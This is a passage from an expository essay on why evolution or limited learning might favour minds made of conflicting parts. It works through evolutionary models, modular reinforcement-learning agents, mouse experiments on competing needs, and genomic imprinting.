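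Suppose the energy saving gives divided animals 1.03 offspring instead of 1.02. If failing to adjust reduces their offspring by less than about 1%, they do better even in the unfamiliar state, which is the kind of case the proof covers. They can withstand a larger loss if that state is rare. If it occurs in one generation out of ten, the saving over the other nine helps offset the loss, and the divided population stays ahead, mutations aside, as long as the loss is below about 9%.

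Bisin and Iantchev also argue that conflict itself is useful when conditions change, because it lets a population diversify. Spreading risk can help a family line. If parents have four offspring when their behaviour suits the season and none when it doesn't, a family whose members all behave the same way dies out in its first bad season. A family that splits evenly between two behaviours, one suited to each kind of season, averages two offspring per parent every season.

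But that family needs its members to differ from one another, and each member could have a unified mind, so the link with inner conflict is indirect. If a foraging animal's modules all favour 4 hours, two of them must change before it forages longer, but if one already favours 5, only one more must change. Disagreement inside an animal therefore brings its descendants closer to a different behaviour, which may turn out to be the right one.

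In Bisin and Iantchev's second worked example, the environment switches every generation. We can think of 4 hours of foraging as best in one state and 6 in the other, with 5 as a compromise. They report that 78% of the population has internal conflict, though the right eigenvector gives about 68%. Some animals have a module with the right policy for each state but still choose the wrong policy in both. For example, if the advisers recommend 5 and 6 hours and the motivational module prefers 4, the animal always forages for 5.

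Selection doesn't reward diversity in this example, however. An animal that always forages for 4 hours has 1.03 offspring in one generation, and each of those has about 0.99 in the next, which makes 1.019 grandchildren. Always foraging for 6 hours gives the same two numbers in the opposite order. Always foraging for 5 hours gives about 1.009 offspring in each generation, and again 1.019 grandchildren. All three behaviours are equally good over a full cycle, so selection does little to remove mutations, and they spread through the population. The proposition behind this example establishes that conflict and mistaken behaviour persist when conditions keep changing, but not that a population with conflict grows faster than a similar one without it.

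### Desires that correct bad estimates

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a different reason why evolution might favour a mind that seems at odds with itself. They ask why people want food and sex for their own sake rather than only wanting descendants. In their model, a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants. But that understanding is hard to evolve. A mutation can make someone like carrots slightly more, whereas building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take a vast number of coordinated changes.

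The person in the model decides whether to accept an option, such as a meal. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Let Δ be the true change in the chance of success if the person accepts, and let *D* be the person's estimate of it. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of accepting has an extra utility *y*, so the person accepts if *D* + *y* is above zero. The model's crucial restriction is that the person must use the same rule to turn every signal into a probability, however reliable the signal is. The best *y* for evolution to choose then satisfies

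$$E[\Delta \mid D = -y] = 0$$

The person should be undecided exactly when accepting makes no difference on average. If the estimates are accurate, *y* is zero and eating needs no pleasure of its own. If people tend to undervalue a meal when they are close to undecided, *y* should be positive.

One of their examples concerns a steak. Refusing it leads to success half the time, but the person's signal about this is useless and can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The person knows the chance of success after accepting, which lies between 3/8 and 3/4 if the steak is ready to eat, and between 1/8 and 1 if it must first be hunted, because some hunts are much more dangerous than others. The average is the same in both cases, but the person's knowledge is more useful when deciding whether to hunt. The best push toward accepting is therefore only 1/8 for the hunt, compared with 3/8 for the ready steak.

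Evolution can't make the same steak taste different depending on where it came from, but it can attach a pleasure of 1/8 to eating steak and a displeasure of 1/4 to leaving one that the person can see and smell. Someone facing a ready steak then succeeds 56.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% without the displeasure. Raising the pleasure of eating steak to 3/8 in every situation would help the person facing a ready steak just as much, but it would lower hunters' success from 60.3% to 59.2%.

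This combination produces temptation. The person may avoid a steakhouse even if they know they would order the salad, because resisting the steak would be unpleasant. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that such internal conflict is "not some evolutionary error" and is not merely a result of modern life.

They explain irrational fear in a similar way. Suppose each trip through a swamp with poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal bite, and nothing noticeable happens on the other trips. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe has a 63% chance of dying within a thousand trips. A poisonous mushroom might kill twice as often per meal, but survivors get ill and don't eat it again. A fear of snakes that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful than a similar fear of mushrooms.

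In this model, as in Jimenez-Gomez's, evolution improves fitness by giving people desires that differ from fitness. But this model has only one decision-maker, with one utility function, which ranks eating the steak above resisting it and can rank an evening with no steak in sight above both. The model doesn't give the estimates and the urges separate objectives, even if we describe them as different parts of the mind. It explains why temptation can be useful, but not why a brain would contain conflicting agents.

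*The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) makes a related argument about people who routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. It suggests that this gap between wanting and enjoying may solve a problem in evolution's design of human desires.

### Or a leftover of clumsy evolution?

Conflict might not be useful at all. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised biologists for their faith in natural selection as an "optimizing agent". Two years earlier, the biologist François Jacob had compared evolution to a tinkerer, who uses what is lying around, rather than an engineer, who starts with a blank sheet and any materials. In Jacob's example, quoted in Edge's *What scientific term or concept ought to be more widely known?* (2017), an old bicycle wheel becomes a roulette wheel.

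The economist Jeffrey Ely modelled this idea mathematically in *Kludged* (2011), which defines a kludge as a small adaptation that compensates for a basic flaw in a design without removing it. As kludges accumulate, behaviour can stay worse than it needs to be forever, even if evolution keeps producing innovations with no upper limit on their size. According to van den Akker's (2021) description of an earlier version of the paper, the organism sometimes gains two new computational steps, the best possible additions to those it already has. At other times, mutations rearrange some of the existing steps.

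A simplified case shows how an organism can get stuck with a flawed design. Suppose the design has two steps, and removing the flaw requires every step to mutate in the same generation, each with a probability of 0.1. The chance of repair is then 1 in 100 per generation. If the design gains two more steps every ten generations, each of which works well only because the flaw is still there, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, then to 1 in a million. Added up over all future generations, the chance that the flaw is ever removed is only about 10%.

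The psychologist Gary Marcus applies the idea to inner conflict in his book *Kluge*. In an online discussion, The WELL's *Gary Marcus, Kluge* (2008), he describes a split between mainly reflexive ancestral mechanisms and newer systems for long-term planning. The older system still "holds the steering wheel", perhaps just because it is older, so people plan to lose weight and then drink milkshakes.

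But a failed plan is weak evidence of bad design. The review *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* lists four things that an apparent flaw might be: a kluge, an adaptation that solves a problem we have overlooked, a trade-off where fixing one feature would worsen another, or a good strategy in the wrong environment. It argues that Marcus is too quick to call an error a kluge and rarely traces the evolutionary path that would have produced one. The milkshake could fit any of the four. On Samuelson and Swinkels's account, for example, the temptation to drink it could usefully correct people's poor estimates of when food will run out.

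The explanations differ over what would happen if evolution could redesign the brain from scratch. In Ely's model, a fresh design would perform better, but small changes can't reach it. Bisin and Iantchev say that nothing in their model stops the modules from joining into a unified mind, but that in sufficiently advanced organisms selection would eliminate such a merger because it wouldn't benefit the organism. Both explanations could be partly right about the same brain. A second module might have arisen by accident and then persisted because it protected the animal from the effects of mutations.

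### A limit on copying rather than computing

In Bisin and Iantchev's stable environment, selection favours the divided mind because mutation keeps the unified mind from reliably passing its design on to its offspring. A shortage of computing power isn't the cause, since an unmutated unified mind already takes the best action. If genes never mutated and both designs used the same energy, the two populations would grow equally fast. Differences in energy use can add to the divided design's advantage, and limited precision counts against it in changing conditions, but the first proposition doesn't depend on either.

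Bisin and Iantchev's model therefore gives a different reason for a divided mind from the one Livnat and Pippenger found in 2006. With enough extra components, the conflict Livnat and Pippenger describe would be unnecessary on any fixed task. In Bisin and Iantchev's model, extra components wouldn't remove the reason for division and could strengthen it, because a larger brain has more parts that mutations can affect.

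The kind of conflict differs too. Bisin and Iantchev say modules conflict when their policies differ. A damaged adviser that recommends 5 hours of foraging can therefore conflict with the other adviser even if their objectives aren't opposed. For opposed objectives, Bisin and Iantchev draw on a model by Thaler and Shefrin in which a farsighted planner restrains a doer who cares only about the present. They approximate it with two advisers that have different degrees of self-control. If one recommends spending 50 of an income of 100, the other recommends 80, and the motivational module prefers 60, the person spends 50.

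Those advisers have different goals because the model gives them different utility functions, whereas the advisers in the theorem start with the same correct policy and come to differ only through mutation. So the theorem can help explain why a brain would keep two advisers and a module to choose between them, but not why one adviser should be patient and the other impulsive.

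## Do learning agents with limited experience do better with several goals?

Animals also have to learn from the limited experience of one lifetime. Even if a brain had room for a perfect policy and genes copied that brain faithfully, the animal might die before learning the policy. Some computer scientists have found that artificial learners cope better with limited experience if they consist of several parts, each with its own goal.

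The experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Many of these agents learn a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then continues acting, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much as a reward now, and one two steps later counts 0.81 times as much.

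According to *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, the computation required by standard reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation. If an animal has four bodily needs and each can be at ten levels, it has 10,000 combinations to learn about. Four learners that each followed a single need would have only 40 levels to learn about in total.

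### One learner against four

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a simulated grid with a different resource in each corner. An agent starts in the centre, sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it and moves one square at a time. It has four internal levels, which we can think of as food, water, salt and warmth. Each level starts at 0.5, falls by 0.004 per step and rises when the agent stands where the matching resource is plentiful. The agent's task is to keep all four levels at 5.

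The resources never run out, so the needs compete only because the agent can't be in two corners at once. It has plenty of time to walk between them, since a level of 5 takes 1,250 steps to fall to zero. Finding the corners is harder, because nearly all of each resource lies within about three squares of its corner. Each agent has one life of 30,000 steps and must learn while its levels are falling.

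The first design is a single deep Q-network, a kind of neural network that researchers had used in 2013 to play Atari games. It learns from one combined reward. If $h_i$ is the level of need *i* and $h_i^*$ is its target, the agent's overall drive is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} (h_i^* - h_i)^4}$$

and its reward for each step is the amount by which *D* falls. The second design has four smaller Q-networks, one for each need. Each network's drive is $(h_i^* - h_i)^2$, so its reward depends on that need alone. To choose an action in situation *s*, the agent adds up the four Q-values for each action and takes the one with the highest total:

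$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_a \sum_{i=1}^{4} Q_i(s, a)$$

Suppose only two networks affected which way the agent went. If the food network assigned a value of 5 to a step north and 4 to a step east, and the water network assigned them 1 and 4, the agent would go east, because the values for east add up to 8 and those for north to 6. With the food network alone, it would have gone north.

Both designs have about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the divided agent has no advantage in size. Dulberg and colleagues also found that the single network did best with a discount factor of 0.5, and they used that value for both designs.

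Learners of this kind usually need a period of random action to discover what their world contains. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from one step to 10,000. The single network performed better with longer periods. The divided agent did at least as well as the best single networks with a period of only one step, and with 1% of its later actions random. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the conflict between the networks replaces random exploration. When the food network determines the agent's action, the agent goes to places that the water network would not have chosen, and the water network learns from the trip.

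Halfway through some of the agents' lives, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, higher than any level the agents had encountered. The single network stopped keeping the other three needs balanced and didn't clearly recover, while the divided agent kept them steady.

A fuller study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in various environments. The divided agents again explored without outside prompting and coped well when the world changed. They also balanced their needs more easily than single learners as the number of needs grew. Supporting analysis attributed the last two advantages to this built-in exploration and to a more efficient representation of the world. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), says the results suggest that a modular design improves efficiency in complex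 environments.

### The two designs have different rewards

The designs in the 2022 experiment differ in more than their number of learners, because the combined reward is not the sum of the separate ones. Suppose one level is 4 units below its target and the other three are 1 unit below. The single network earns about 6.9 for reducing the largest shortfall to 3, but only 0.03 for removing one of the small ones. The separate networks earn 7 and 1 for the same improvements. Dulberg and colleagues scored the agents by adding up the plain deviations from the targets, which counts both improvements equally, so the separate rewards are closer to the measure of success.

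The difference is greatest in the test with the fixed level. When three levels are 1 unit too low and the fourth is on target, removing one shortfall gives the single network a reward of about 0.32. When the fourth level is stuck at 20, its deviation of 15 dominates the sum under the square root, and the same improvement gives a reward of about 0.002. A separate network receives 1 in both cases. The single network may have lost its balance partly because it received almost no reward for keeping the other needs in balance.

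A fairer test would define the combined drive as a plain sum of squares. The combined reward would then equal the sum of the separate rewards, and any remaining advantage would have to come from dividing the learner. This flaw weakens the evidence on sudden change, but it doesn't explain the whole result, because the divided agent also needed far less random exploration.

### An agent that values novelty more than food

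There is also a theoretical reason why a limited learner might need an objective that differs from its designer's. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, distinguish the designer's reward, which measures success, from the internal reward that the agent tries to maximise. Let *θ* stand for the agent's design, including its limits, and let $V_E$ be the designer's score for the agent's whole history. The best internal reward is

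$$R_I^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{R_I} \; E[V_E \mid R_I, \theta]$$

The best internal reward cannot score worse than the designer's own reward, because the designer's reward is one of the candidates. It scores better if another candidate makes up for the agent's limits.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. There is always exactly one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it can't see a worm until reaching it, and it can't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

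Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an internal reward with two parts, one for having just eaten and one for doing something it hadn't done recently. If the bird last took the same action in the same location *c* steps ago, the novelty part is 1 − 1/*c*. Repeating an action after 2 steps scores 0.5, and after 20 steps it scores 0.95. A search for the best weights gave 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty.

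| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Moves at random | 6 |
| Best internal reward | 75 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 115 |

The bird that cared only about eating caught about one worm in 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. The best forgetful bird put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on food. Seeking novelty partly made up for the missing memory, because the bird was unlikely to find a worm in a corridor it had just visited.

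In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Rewarding novelty helped most at intermediate planning depths. It didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, and at a depth of eight steps, enough to reach any worm, rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. The benefit of conflict may also peak at intermediate circuit sizes, since the smallest circuits have no room for agents and the largest don't need them.

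A third task is closer to the problem of limited experience. A two-jointed arm had to swing its tip above a line, and its score depended on how many steps it took to succeed 50 times, so slow learning worsened the score. An internal reward for the height of the tip improved the score at every level of detail in the learner's representation except the coarsest. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* lists limited data among the limits that a good internal reward can offset.

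Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to evolution, which in effect selects an animal's rewards by its reproductive success. This resembles Samuelson and Swinkels's account of why people enjoy food for its own sake. A designer has to find the right reward, which Sorg and colleagues did by simulating many candidates. A poor choice can lead an agent away from its task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents in a simulated building must find a key and unlock a door. They have artificial needs to explore, grasp and open things, and the paper examines how they can satisfy those needs without solving the task, for instance through an action that resets all the needs to zero.

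### Why a shared goal is hard to learn from

The bird has a single goal, so Sorg and colleagues' result doesn't give a reason for conflict. Wolpert and Tumer's work on collectives extends the idea to many agents. In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) reports that in many experiments, collectives performed far better, sometimes by orders of magnitude, when agents had well-chosen private utilities than when every agent had the world utility.

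For example, suppose 100 agents each succeed or fail at a job, and the world utility *G* is the number of successes. One agent has two methods, one that always works and one that never does. If its reward is *G*, choosing the right method adds 1 to a total that also depends on the other 99 agents. If each of them succeeds half the time at random, their total typically varies by about 5. The agent would have to try each method about 200 times before the difference between the methods' average rewards was twice its standard error.

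The agent learns much faster from the difference reward, which is what the group achieves minus what it would have achieved without that agent:

$$U_i = G(\text{all agents}) - G(\text{all agents except } i)$$

In the example, this reward is 1 for the method that works and 0 for the other, so one trial of each is enough. With unlimited experience, the agent would choose the right method under either reward.

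The difference reward is also what Wolpert calls factored, meaning that when an agent changes only its own behaviour, its private utility rises if and only if the world utility rises. The second term in the formula doesn't depend on what the agent does, so a change in its behaviour changes both utilities by the same amount.

Agents with factored utilities can still be in conflict under the 2006 result's definition. Suppose one scout watches the north side of a colony while a second scout rests, and watching the north is worth 10. The first scout's difference reward is 10. The second scout could climb a tree and watch both the north and the east, which is worth 11 in total. If it does, the colony's total and the second scout's reward each rise by 1. But the colony would now lose nothing if the first scout left, so the first scout's reward falls from 10 to 0 as the second's rises.

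Limited experience can therefore make it worthwhile to give agents conflicting objectives. This conflict is milder than the one between Builder and Wrecker, because no agent can gain by harming the whole. Wolpert also identifies conditions, described as relatively rare, in which private utilities of this kind should perform poorly. Calculating the difference reward also requires estimating what would have happened without the agent. In a brain, the circuits for this estimate could use up some of the resources that faster learning saves.

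### When every part expects to be in charge

Separate goals can also mislead the parts about the future. The networks in Dulberg and colleagues' divided agent use Q-learning. After each step, network *i* moves its estimate for the action just taken toward

$$r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a')$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $s'$ is the new situation and $a'$ is the next action. The maximum assumes that the agent will next do whatever suits need *i* best. But the other networks have votes too, so the agent often does something else.

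The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars had proposed the basic design in 2003, with separate learners whose Q-values a central arbitrator adds up. They also showed that the whole agent can behave suboptimally if each part uses Q-learning. For example, suppose an animal stands at a fork with food on the left and water on the right, each worth 1. It can have only one of them, and it can also wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two parts learn these values:

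| Action | Food part | Water part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each part values waiting at 0.9 because it assumes the animal will take that part's preferred action on the next step. Waiting has the highest total, so the animal waits. Waiting changes nothing, so the animal makes the same choice at every step and never eats or drinks.

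The remedy is a learning rule called Sarsa, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the whole agent actually takes next:

$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a'_{\text{actual}})$$

While the animal waits, both parts now learn that waiting leads only to more waiting. The values they give to waiting fall until they total less than 1, and the animal sets off, say to the left. From then on, waiting one more step is worth 0.9 to the food part and nothing to the water part. This is still less than 1 in total, so the animal keeps choosing left.

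Russell and Zimdars showed that the whole agent reaches the best policy if every part learns with Sarsa. This works because the parts all predict the results of the same joint behaviour, so their predictions add up to a prediction of the total reward. With Q-learning, each part predicts the results of different future behaviour, and the agent can follow only one of these behaviours.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that with Sarsa, a part that sees only its own piece of the world can't accurately estimate the joint policy, so its learning may never converge. For instance, a food part that can't see water can't predict when the animal will leave to drink. Letting each part ignore most of the world saves the most learning, but it may also rule out Sarsa as a remedy.

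Dulberg and colleagues' networks all saw the whole local view and all four levels, so they could have used Sarsa. But using Q-learning probably did little harm in this world. At the fork, a discount factor of 0.5 would reduce the total for waiting to 1, no better than going. The grid also lets an agent visit one corner and then another, so no choice is final. The same design could do much worse in tasks that reward long-term planning.

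### Giving control to the part with the most to lose

The parts can also compete for control instead of adding up their votes. In Humphrys's *An abstract decentralised model of mind*, each part has its own reward and proposes an action with a bid, and the creature obeys the highest bidder. In one example, one part seeks food and another always tries to hide. The food part tends to win when the creature is carrying nothing, and the hiding part tends to win when the creature has food. The creature therefore fetches food and brings it home, although neither part has that goal.

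If every part that lost simply raised its bid, the bids would grow forever. Humphrys instead has each part learn what it loses when the creature obeys another. If part *i* would choose $a_i$ and part *k* is in control and chooses $a_k$, then part *i* bids

$$W_i = Q_i(s, a_i) - Q_i(s, a_k)$$

A part with little at stake bids low, and so does one that happens to like what the present winner is doing. Humphrys proves that this process always settles on a winner, but the winner can depend on which part starts in control. Suppose three parts cause each other these losses:

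| Part in control | Loss to food | Loss to safety | Loss to warmth | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safety | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Warmth | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

If food starts in control, safety takes over with a bid of 5 and keeps control, because warmth bids only 4 against it. If safety starts in control without having bid for it, warmth takes over with a bid of 4 and keeps control, because neither of the others bids more than 3. Adding up Q-values would always choose warmth, which has the smallest total loss. It could also choose a compromise that was no part's favourite, while Humphrys's scheme always chooses one part's favourite action.

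Humphrys wanted a mind that could organise itself without a central reward or an all-knowing controller, and suggested how evolution might have started one. A mutation could build two links from the senses to the muscles, each of which would act to control the body as if it were the only link.

### Opposed goals or separate learning?

Dulberg and colleagues' networks are in conflict under the definition used for the 2006 result. If the food network output a higher value for going to the food, the agent might go there sooner, at the expense of the water network's reward. But the learning rule trains each network to predict its own reward, not to inflate its values, and the agent adds up the predictions. If the networks used Sarsa and the total reward were the sum of the separate ones, the agent would have a single goal.

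Dividing a learner into modules can help even when it has only one task. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compares navigating agents with specialised modules to "holistic" agents without them. The modular agents were better at learning how to balance what they observed against their own predictions. The holistic agents needed ten times as much training to learn the right balance, and even then did worse in unfamiliar conditions. Since the modules served the same task, the modular agents' advantage can't have come from opposed goals.

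*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) tested learning robots in swarms with the difference reward, which aligns each robot's goal with the swarm's, and with a self-interested reward that counts only the robot's own time lost to collisions. Robots with a modular representation performed equally well under both rewards, while robots using another learning method did much worse with the self-interested one. The researchers can't yet explain this result, but it suggests that how a learner organises its knowledge can matter more than whether its goal matches the group's. The comparison is less direct here because the modules were inside each robot, while the conflict was between robots.

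Exploration is the advantage most likely to depend on opposed goals. To test this, researchers could compare a divided agent, whose networks have separate needs, with an agent built from four networks that all learn from the same combined reward. Those four networks would start with different random settings, so they would disagree at first and might lead each other to new places. As they learned, they would come to agree, and this source of exploration would fade. The divided agent's networks would keep disagreeing as long as their needs conflicted. If the divided agent still explored better, the difference would be due to its opposed goals. The 2022 experiment compared only one combined learner with one divided learner, so it can't show whether the advantage came from opposed goals or just from having several networks.

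Changing needs can also keep a single learner exploring. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an agent that kept exploring and foraging for the resources its body needed. An animal that has just eaten has a reason to look for water, even if one learner handles both needs.

The limit on experience also changes during an animal's life, unlike a limit on brain size. If opposed goals are useful mainly because they help an animal explore, they should help most when it is young or has just moved somewhere unfamiliar. A single learner should be able to catch up once it knows where everything is, unless the world keeps changing and makes that knowledge out of date.

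## Does conflict seen in animals and people support the models?

The models trace inner conflict to different limits, so they disagree about what should make it grow or shrink.

| Limit | What should change the conflict |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The size of the brain compared with the difficulty of its tasks, over many generations |
| Energy within the brain | The supply at the moment, since systems stop competing when they all have enough |
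| Faithful copying of genes | The mutations an animal has inherited, so families should differ in which parts disagree |
| Experience | Age and unfamiliar surroundings, if conflict helps animals explore |

The prediction about computing power is the hardest to check. Tiring an animal or giving it a harder puzzle doesn't change how its brain is organised, so an immediate change in its behaviour would be little evidence about which brain is best. Livnat and Pippenger claim only that the best brain with limited computing power can contain conflict, so an animal without any would not refute them. Experiments can still help to show whether an animal that seems conflicted has parts with opposed objectives.

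### Hungry and thirsty mice

In the philosophical puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty stands halfway between food and water. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, put mice in this position. They held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts that were equally easy to reach. On two thirds of trials, a smell signalled that both food and water were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it got. On the rest, a different smell signalled no reward. The mice continued for hundreds of trials, until they wanted neither food nor water.

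In 22 sessions with 15 mice, the mice made long runs of the same choice and then suddenly switched. Even when the two needs were about equal, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of the runs fit a constant chance of about 6% of switching after each choice. At that rate, the average run lasts 16 choices, and about 15% of runs last more than 30. The mice were therefore not choosing at random or satisfying one need completely before turning to the other. Nor were they always serving the greater need, which would have led to regular alternation once the two were equal. Hunger and thirst did affect the odds, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did.

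In seven of the mice, Richman and colleagues recorded from many brain regions at once, from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. In the last second before each smell, when the mouse couldn't know whether a reward was coming, about 20% of the neurons carried information about the mouse's next choice. Together, the neurons predicted that choice accurately. The prediction failed just before a switch, so the activity was not simply a memory of the last reward.

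The researchers also used light to switch on thirst neurons for ten seconds in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The same stimulation sometimes made a mouse turn to water and sometimes had no visible effect.

### Two agents or one changing goal?

Richman and colleagues explain these results with an equation from the physics of diffusing particles. Let *x* be the state of the brain activity related to needs, and let *E* be a landscape with one hollow for food and another for water. In a simple form, the state moves according to

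$$dx = -g\,\nabla E(x)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The first term pulls the state downhill with a strength set by *g*, and the second pushes it at random with a strength set by *σ*. The state is like a marble on a shaking tray with two hollows, and the marble's position is the mouse's current goal. As the mouse gets thirstier, the water hollow deepens, and drinking makes it shallower. If the tray shook too little, the marble would stay in one hollow and the mouse would go on eating long after it needed to drink. If it shook too much, the mouse would keep switching goals. The model also predicts that mice are more likely to switch after a longer wait between choices, even if their needs stay the same, which is how the mice behaved.

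Richman says in Stanford University's *Survival drives* that thirst and hunger "don't act as direct forces on behavior" but influence the mouse's current goal. This sounds more like one system with a changing goal than two permanent agents. The recordings showed no single region that controlled the switches between goals, although they covered only a small fraction of the brain.

The long runs could also serve a single purpose, as long bouts of feeding and rest do for an animal when travel is dangerous. The spouts in the experiment were side by side, but a mouse might keep a habit that works well where food and water are far apart. Random switching is a crude way to change goals, but it lets the mouse meet both needs over time.

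We could still describe hunger and thirst as agents that each try to deepen their own hollow. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't test how the circuits for one need respond when the circuits for the other change. Activating the thirst neurons doesn't settle the matter, because it falsely signals that the body needs water, and agents on the same team would also respond by seeking water. A better test would weaken the thirst neurons' influence on the mouse's goal without changing what they detect. If the hunger circuits could sense the change and were on the same team, they should gradually pull less strongly toward food.

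### Hunger against pain and fear

An animal can usually put off drinking for a few minutes, but it may have to respond to an injury or a predator immediately. According to The Transmitter, Nicholas Betley's team reported in 2018 that hungry mice spent less time than other mice licking an inflamed paw. Hunger did not change their reaction to brief pain from heat or pressure. The team almost completely stopped the lasting pain from inflammation by activating about 300 hunger neurons that connect to a region involved in pain.

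This pattern makes sense for a single system that serves the whole animal. A mouse can avoid further harm by pulling away from something hot, but it can't wait in its nest for months until a wound heals. A part that cared only about food would benefit from suppressing both kinds of pain. The fact that brief pain persists doesn't rule out such a part, though, because it could have evolved without any means of blocking that pain.

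Fear seems to work differently. Betley's team found no sign that hunger directly suppresses it, and no single place in the brain where the two meet. In results that were still unpublished in 2024, mice that smelled a predator put food first only when the researchers activated a large number of hunger neurons, and the number needed varied from mouse to mouse. Fenselau's team found that hunger neurons strengthen hunger signals and weaken anxiety signals within one small structure, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. The threshold for putting food first could result from two agents opposing each other or from one system comparing the value of food with the risk.

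Researchers have begun to study competing goals in the human brain too. Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026) discuss a "meta-control system" that shifts control from one goal to another. They suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, can send this system information about how desirable the options are. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond yes or no* describes the study as showing how people balance competing goals in real time. But a mind would need to shift control between its goals even if they all belonged to a single agent.

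### Genes with different interests

The main rival to the resource-limit models traces inner conflict to the genes. A small number of genes, called imprinted genes, are active only when inherited from the father or only when inherited from the mother. Trivers gives the example of two that affect the growth of a mouse before birth. A mother may carry young by several fathers, so a gene from one father can spread by making its carrier take more from her, at the expense of the other young. *Igf2*, active only when inherited from the father, makes the newborn about 40% larger. *Igf2r*, active only when inherited from the mother, destroys most of what *Igf2* produces and makes the newborn about 30% smaller. If the two effects multiply, the mouse is 1.4 × 0.7 = 98% of the size it would have been without either.

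Trivers and David Haig extend this idea to the mind. In experimental mice, cells whose genes all come from the father do well in the hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger, but badly in the neocortex. Trivers concludes that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Haig, in *Genomic Imprinting*, argues that agonised indecision would make no sense in a "fitness-maximizing computer" and might be a political argument between agents in the mind. He calls this very speculative and, according to Spurrett, also allows that some inner conflict may come from limits on how perfect an adaptation can be. That second possibility is compatible with explanations like Livnat and Pippenger's.

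The genetic explanation makes a prediction that the resource-limit models don't. In *Kinship asymmetries and the divided self*, Haig expects imprinted genes to affect how relatives treat each other. Trivers considers a female who could mate with her mother's brother's son. A gene she inherited from her mother has a 1/2 chance of being in a child by an unrelated male, but a 5/8 chance if the father is this cousin. If inbreeding lowers the child's prospects by 5%, the gene still does better with the cousin, because 0.95 × 5/8 is about 0.59. A gene from her father does better with the unrelated male, because with the cousin it gets only 0.95 × 1/2, or about 0.48. If the cousin were related through her father instead, her father's genes would do better with the cousin and her mother's with the unrelated male, a reversal that a shortage of neurons gives no reason to expect.

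By the same reasoning, genetic conflict is unlikely in a mouse choosing alone between two spouts, because its choice barely affects its relatives. But the theory doesn't set a sharp limit on which choices can involve such conflict. Trivers suggests that genes from the two parents may even favor different choices between chocolate now and more chocolate tomorrow, because saved chocolate can be shared.

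### Why opposed genes need not make a divided mind

Spurrett accepts that genes in one body can have different interests but denies that this predicts inconsistent behaviour. Suppose a baby would cry for 60 minutes a day without imprinting. Active genes from the father add 30 minutes, and active genes from the mother subtract 20, so the baby cries for 70 minutes. This may not be best for its genes as a whole, but it is a single, stable tendency. Genes can have opposing effects on how a brain develops without leaving any conflict in the finished brain.

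Opposed mechanisms in the finished brain don't prove conflict either. Spurrett points out that animals often have separate sensors for being too hot and too cold. Both serve the same goal of keeping the animal at a safe temperature, and hunger and thirst may also serve a shared goal.

The hypothalamus could still be one of the proxies that Spurrett thinks opposed genes might exploit. If a larger hypothalamus led an animal to do more for itself and less for its mother's relatives, selection could favour paternal genes that enlarged it. Those genes didn't create the hypothalamus, and it need not be an agent.

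Spurrett's point about stable tendencies also applies to Livnat and Pippenger's 2006 result. A fixed circuit gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs, even if its parts are in conflict. So the result doesn't predict that people will change their minds for no apparent reason.

### Inconsistent choices without inner conflict

People do choose inconsistently. Someone might prefer apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. Starting with a pear, this person would pay a cent to swap it for an orange, another for an apple and a third to get the pear back. A popular explanation is that the mind contains several consistent selves that take turns in control.

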